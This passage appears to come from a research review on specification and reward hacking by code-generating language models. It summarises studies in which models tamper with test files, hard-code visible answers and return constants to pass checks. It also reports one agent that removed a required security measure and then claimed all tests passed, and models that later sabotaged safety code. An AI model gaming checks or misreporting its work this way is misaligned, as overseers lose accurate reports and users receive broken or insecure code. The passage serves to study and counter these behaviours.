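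It is less clear which instruction current frontier models follow when a description demands more than a contract. The most striking evidence comes from tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. ImpossibleBench creates these by altering the tests so that a model can pass only by departing from the description. Khalifa and colleagues report that frontier models cheated on up to 76% of its realistic variants. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses similarly altered tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and reports a headline cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, an agent removed a security measure that the description explicitly asked it to preserve, then reported that all the tests passed.

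These results show that models often prioritise passing a check over following the description. But a weak contract does not force that choice, because a correct program satisfies both the contract and the description. SpecGuard is limited as a defence for the same reason. It looks for a proof that no implementation can satisfy both the intended behaviour and the tests, and no such proof exists for a task that is merely underconstrained.

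The train puzzles are closer to weak contracts, since a genuine rule satisfies both the instructions and the checker. The example prompt that Helff and colleagues print explicitly asks for the underlying pattern. GPT-5 still took the shortcut in 4 of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5 nano did so in 368. For formal contracts, the nearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose models sometimes wrote a simpler algorithm than the prompt requested. Both results suggest that models don't always follow the prompt's description, but neither measures how much difference the description makes.

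A direct test would give a model the same weak contract with and without a description of the intended task, then check whether the accepted programs perform that task. It would also need a strong contract for each task to show whether the model could have written a correct program and proved it. None of the studies above reports this comparison for a current frontier model.

### Whether the habit spreads

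A shortcut matters more if a model that learns it on one kind of task goes on to exploit other kinds. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or making the test always succeed. They counted a submission as a hack if it passed the test without solving the original puzzle.

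The researchers first collected about 16,000 sample solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being told to cheat. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the collection and trained them further with GRPO, rewarding any submission that passed.

Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but after fine-tuning on the contaminated collection, reinforcement learning raised its hacking rate to 96.3%. Other models were less susceptible, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero even after the same fine-tuning. A small amount of contamination can therefore lead some models to hack, but not all.

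The behaviour also appeared on HumanEval, where the researchers showed the models up to three tests per task and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had learned to tamper with a test file, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the visible answers, which suggests that they had learned something more general than one trick. The monitor's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

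Tan's run used the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, apparently without such a fine-tuning stage, and still produced shortcuts. One possible reason is that the model rarely overwrote a test file in its initial output, but returned a constant or called an available function often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. If so, a model needs less preparation to exploit weak contracts than to exploit an editable test file. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

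Countdown-Code contains no formal contracts, and none of the verifier-training runs described here tests whether specification hacking spreads to other kinds of tasks. The closest counterpart with a formal verifier is the bypass in *AlphaVerus*, but it spread through examples in the prompt and stayed within a single translation task. A proper test would train one model on weak contracts and another on repaired versions of the same contracts, then compare the two models on unit-test tasks and on contracts with different faults.

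The effects of specification hacking could extend beyond coding shortcuts. Khalifa and colleagues cite research by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Zhang notes that natural errors in a test suite lack the element of cheating that seems to drive this result, because the wrong programs look like honest attempts. Some specification hacks, such as calling an available helper, also look like ordinary programming, but returning a constant despite a detailed description looks much more like cheating.

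The prompt may affect which lesson the model learns. In inoculation prompting, one of the remedies Khalifa and colleagues tested, the training prompt told the model to exploit the loophole, and the researchers removed that instruction afterwards. Hacking then almost disappeared, although the model solved fewer puzzles early in training. By analogy, a model trained on contracts without descriptions might carry the shortcut over to other tasks less often, because it would not have learned to ignore a stated request.

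Their most effective remedy was to remove the hacked examples before fine-tuning. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. This worked because the researchers could check every solution against the original puzzle. A developer who collects verified programs from a stronger model can't filter out the shortcuts this way if the contracts are weak, because the verifier accepts shortcuts as well as real solutions.
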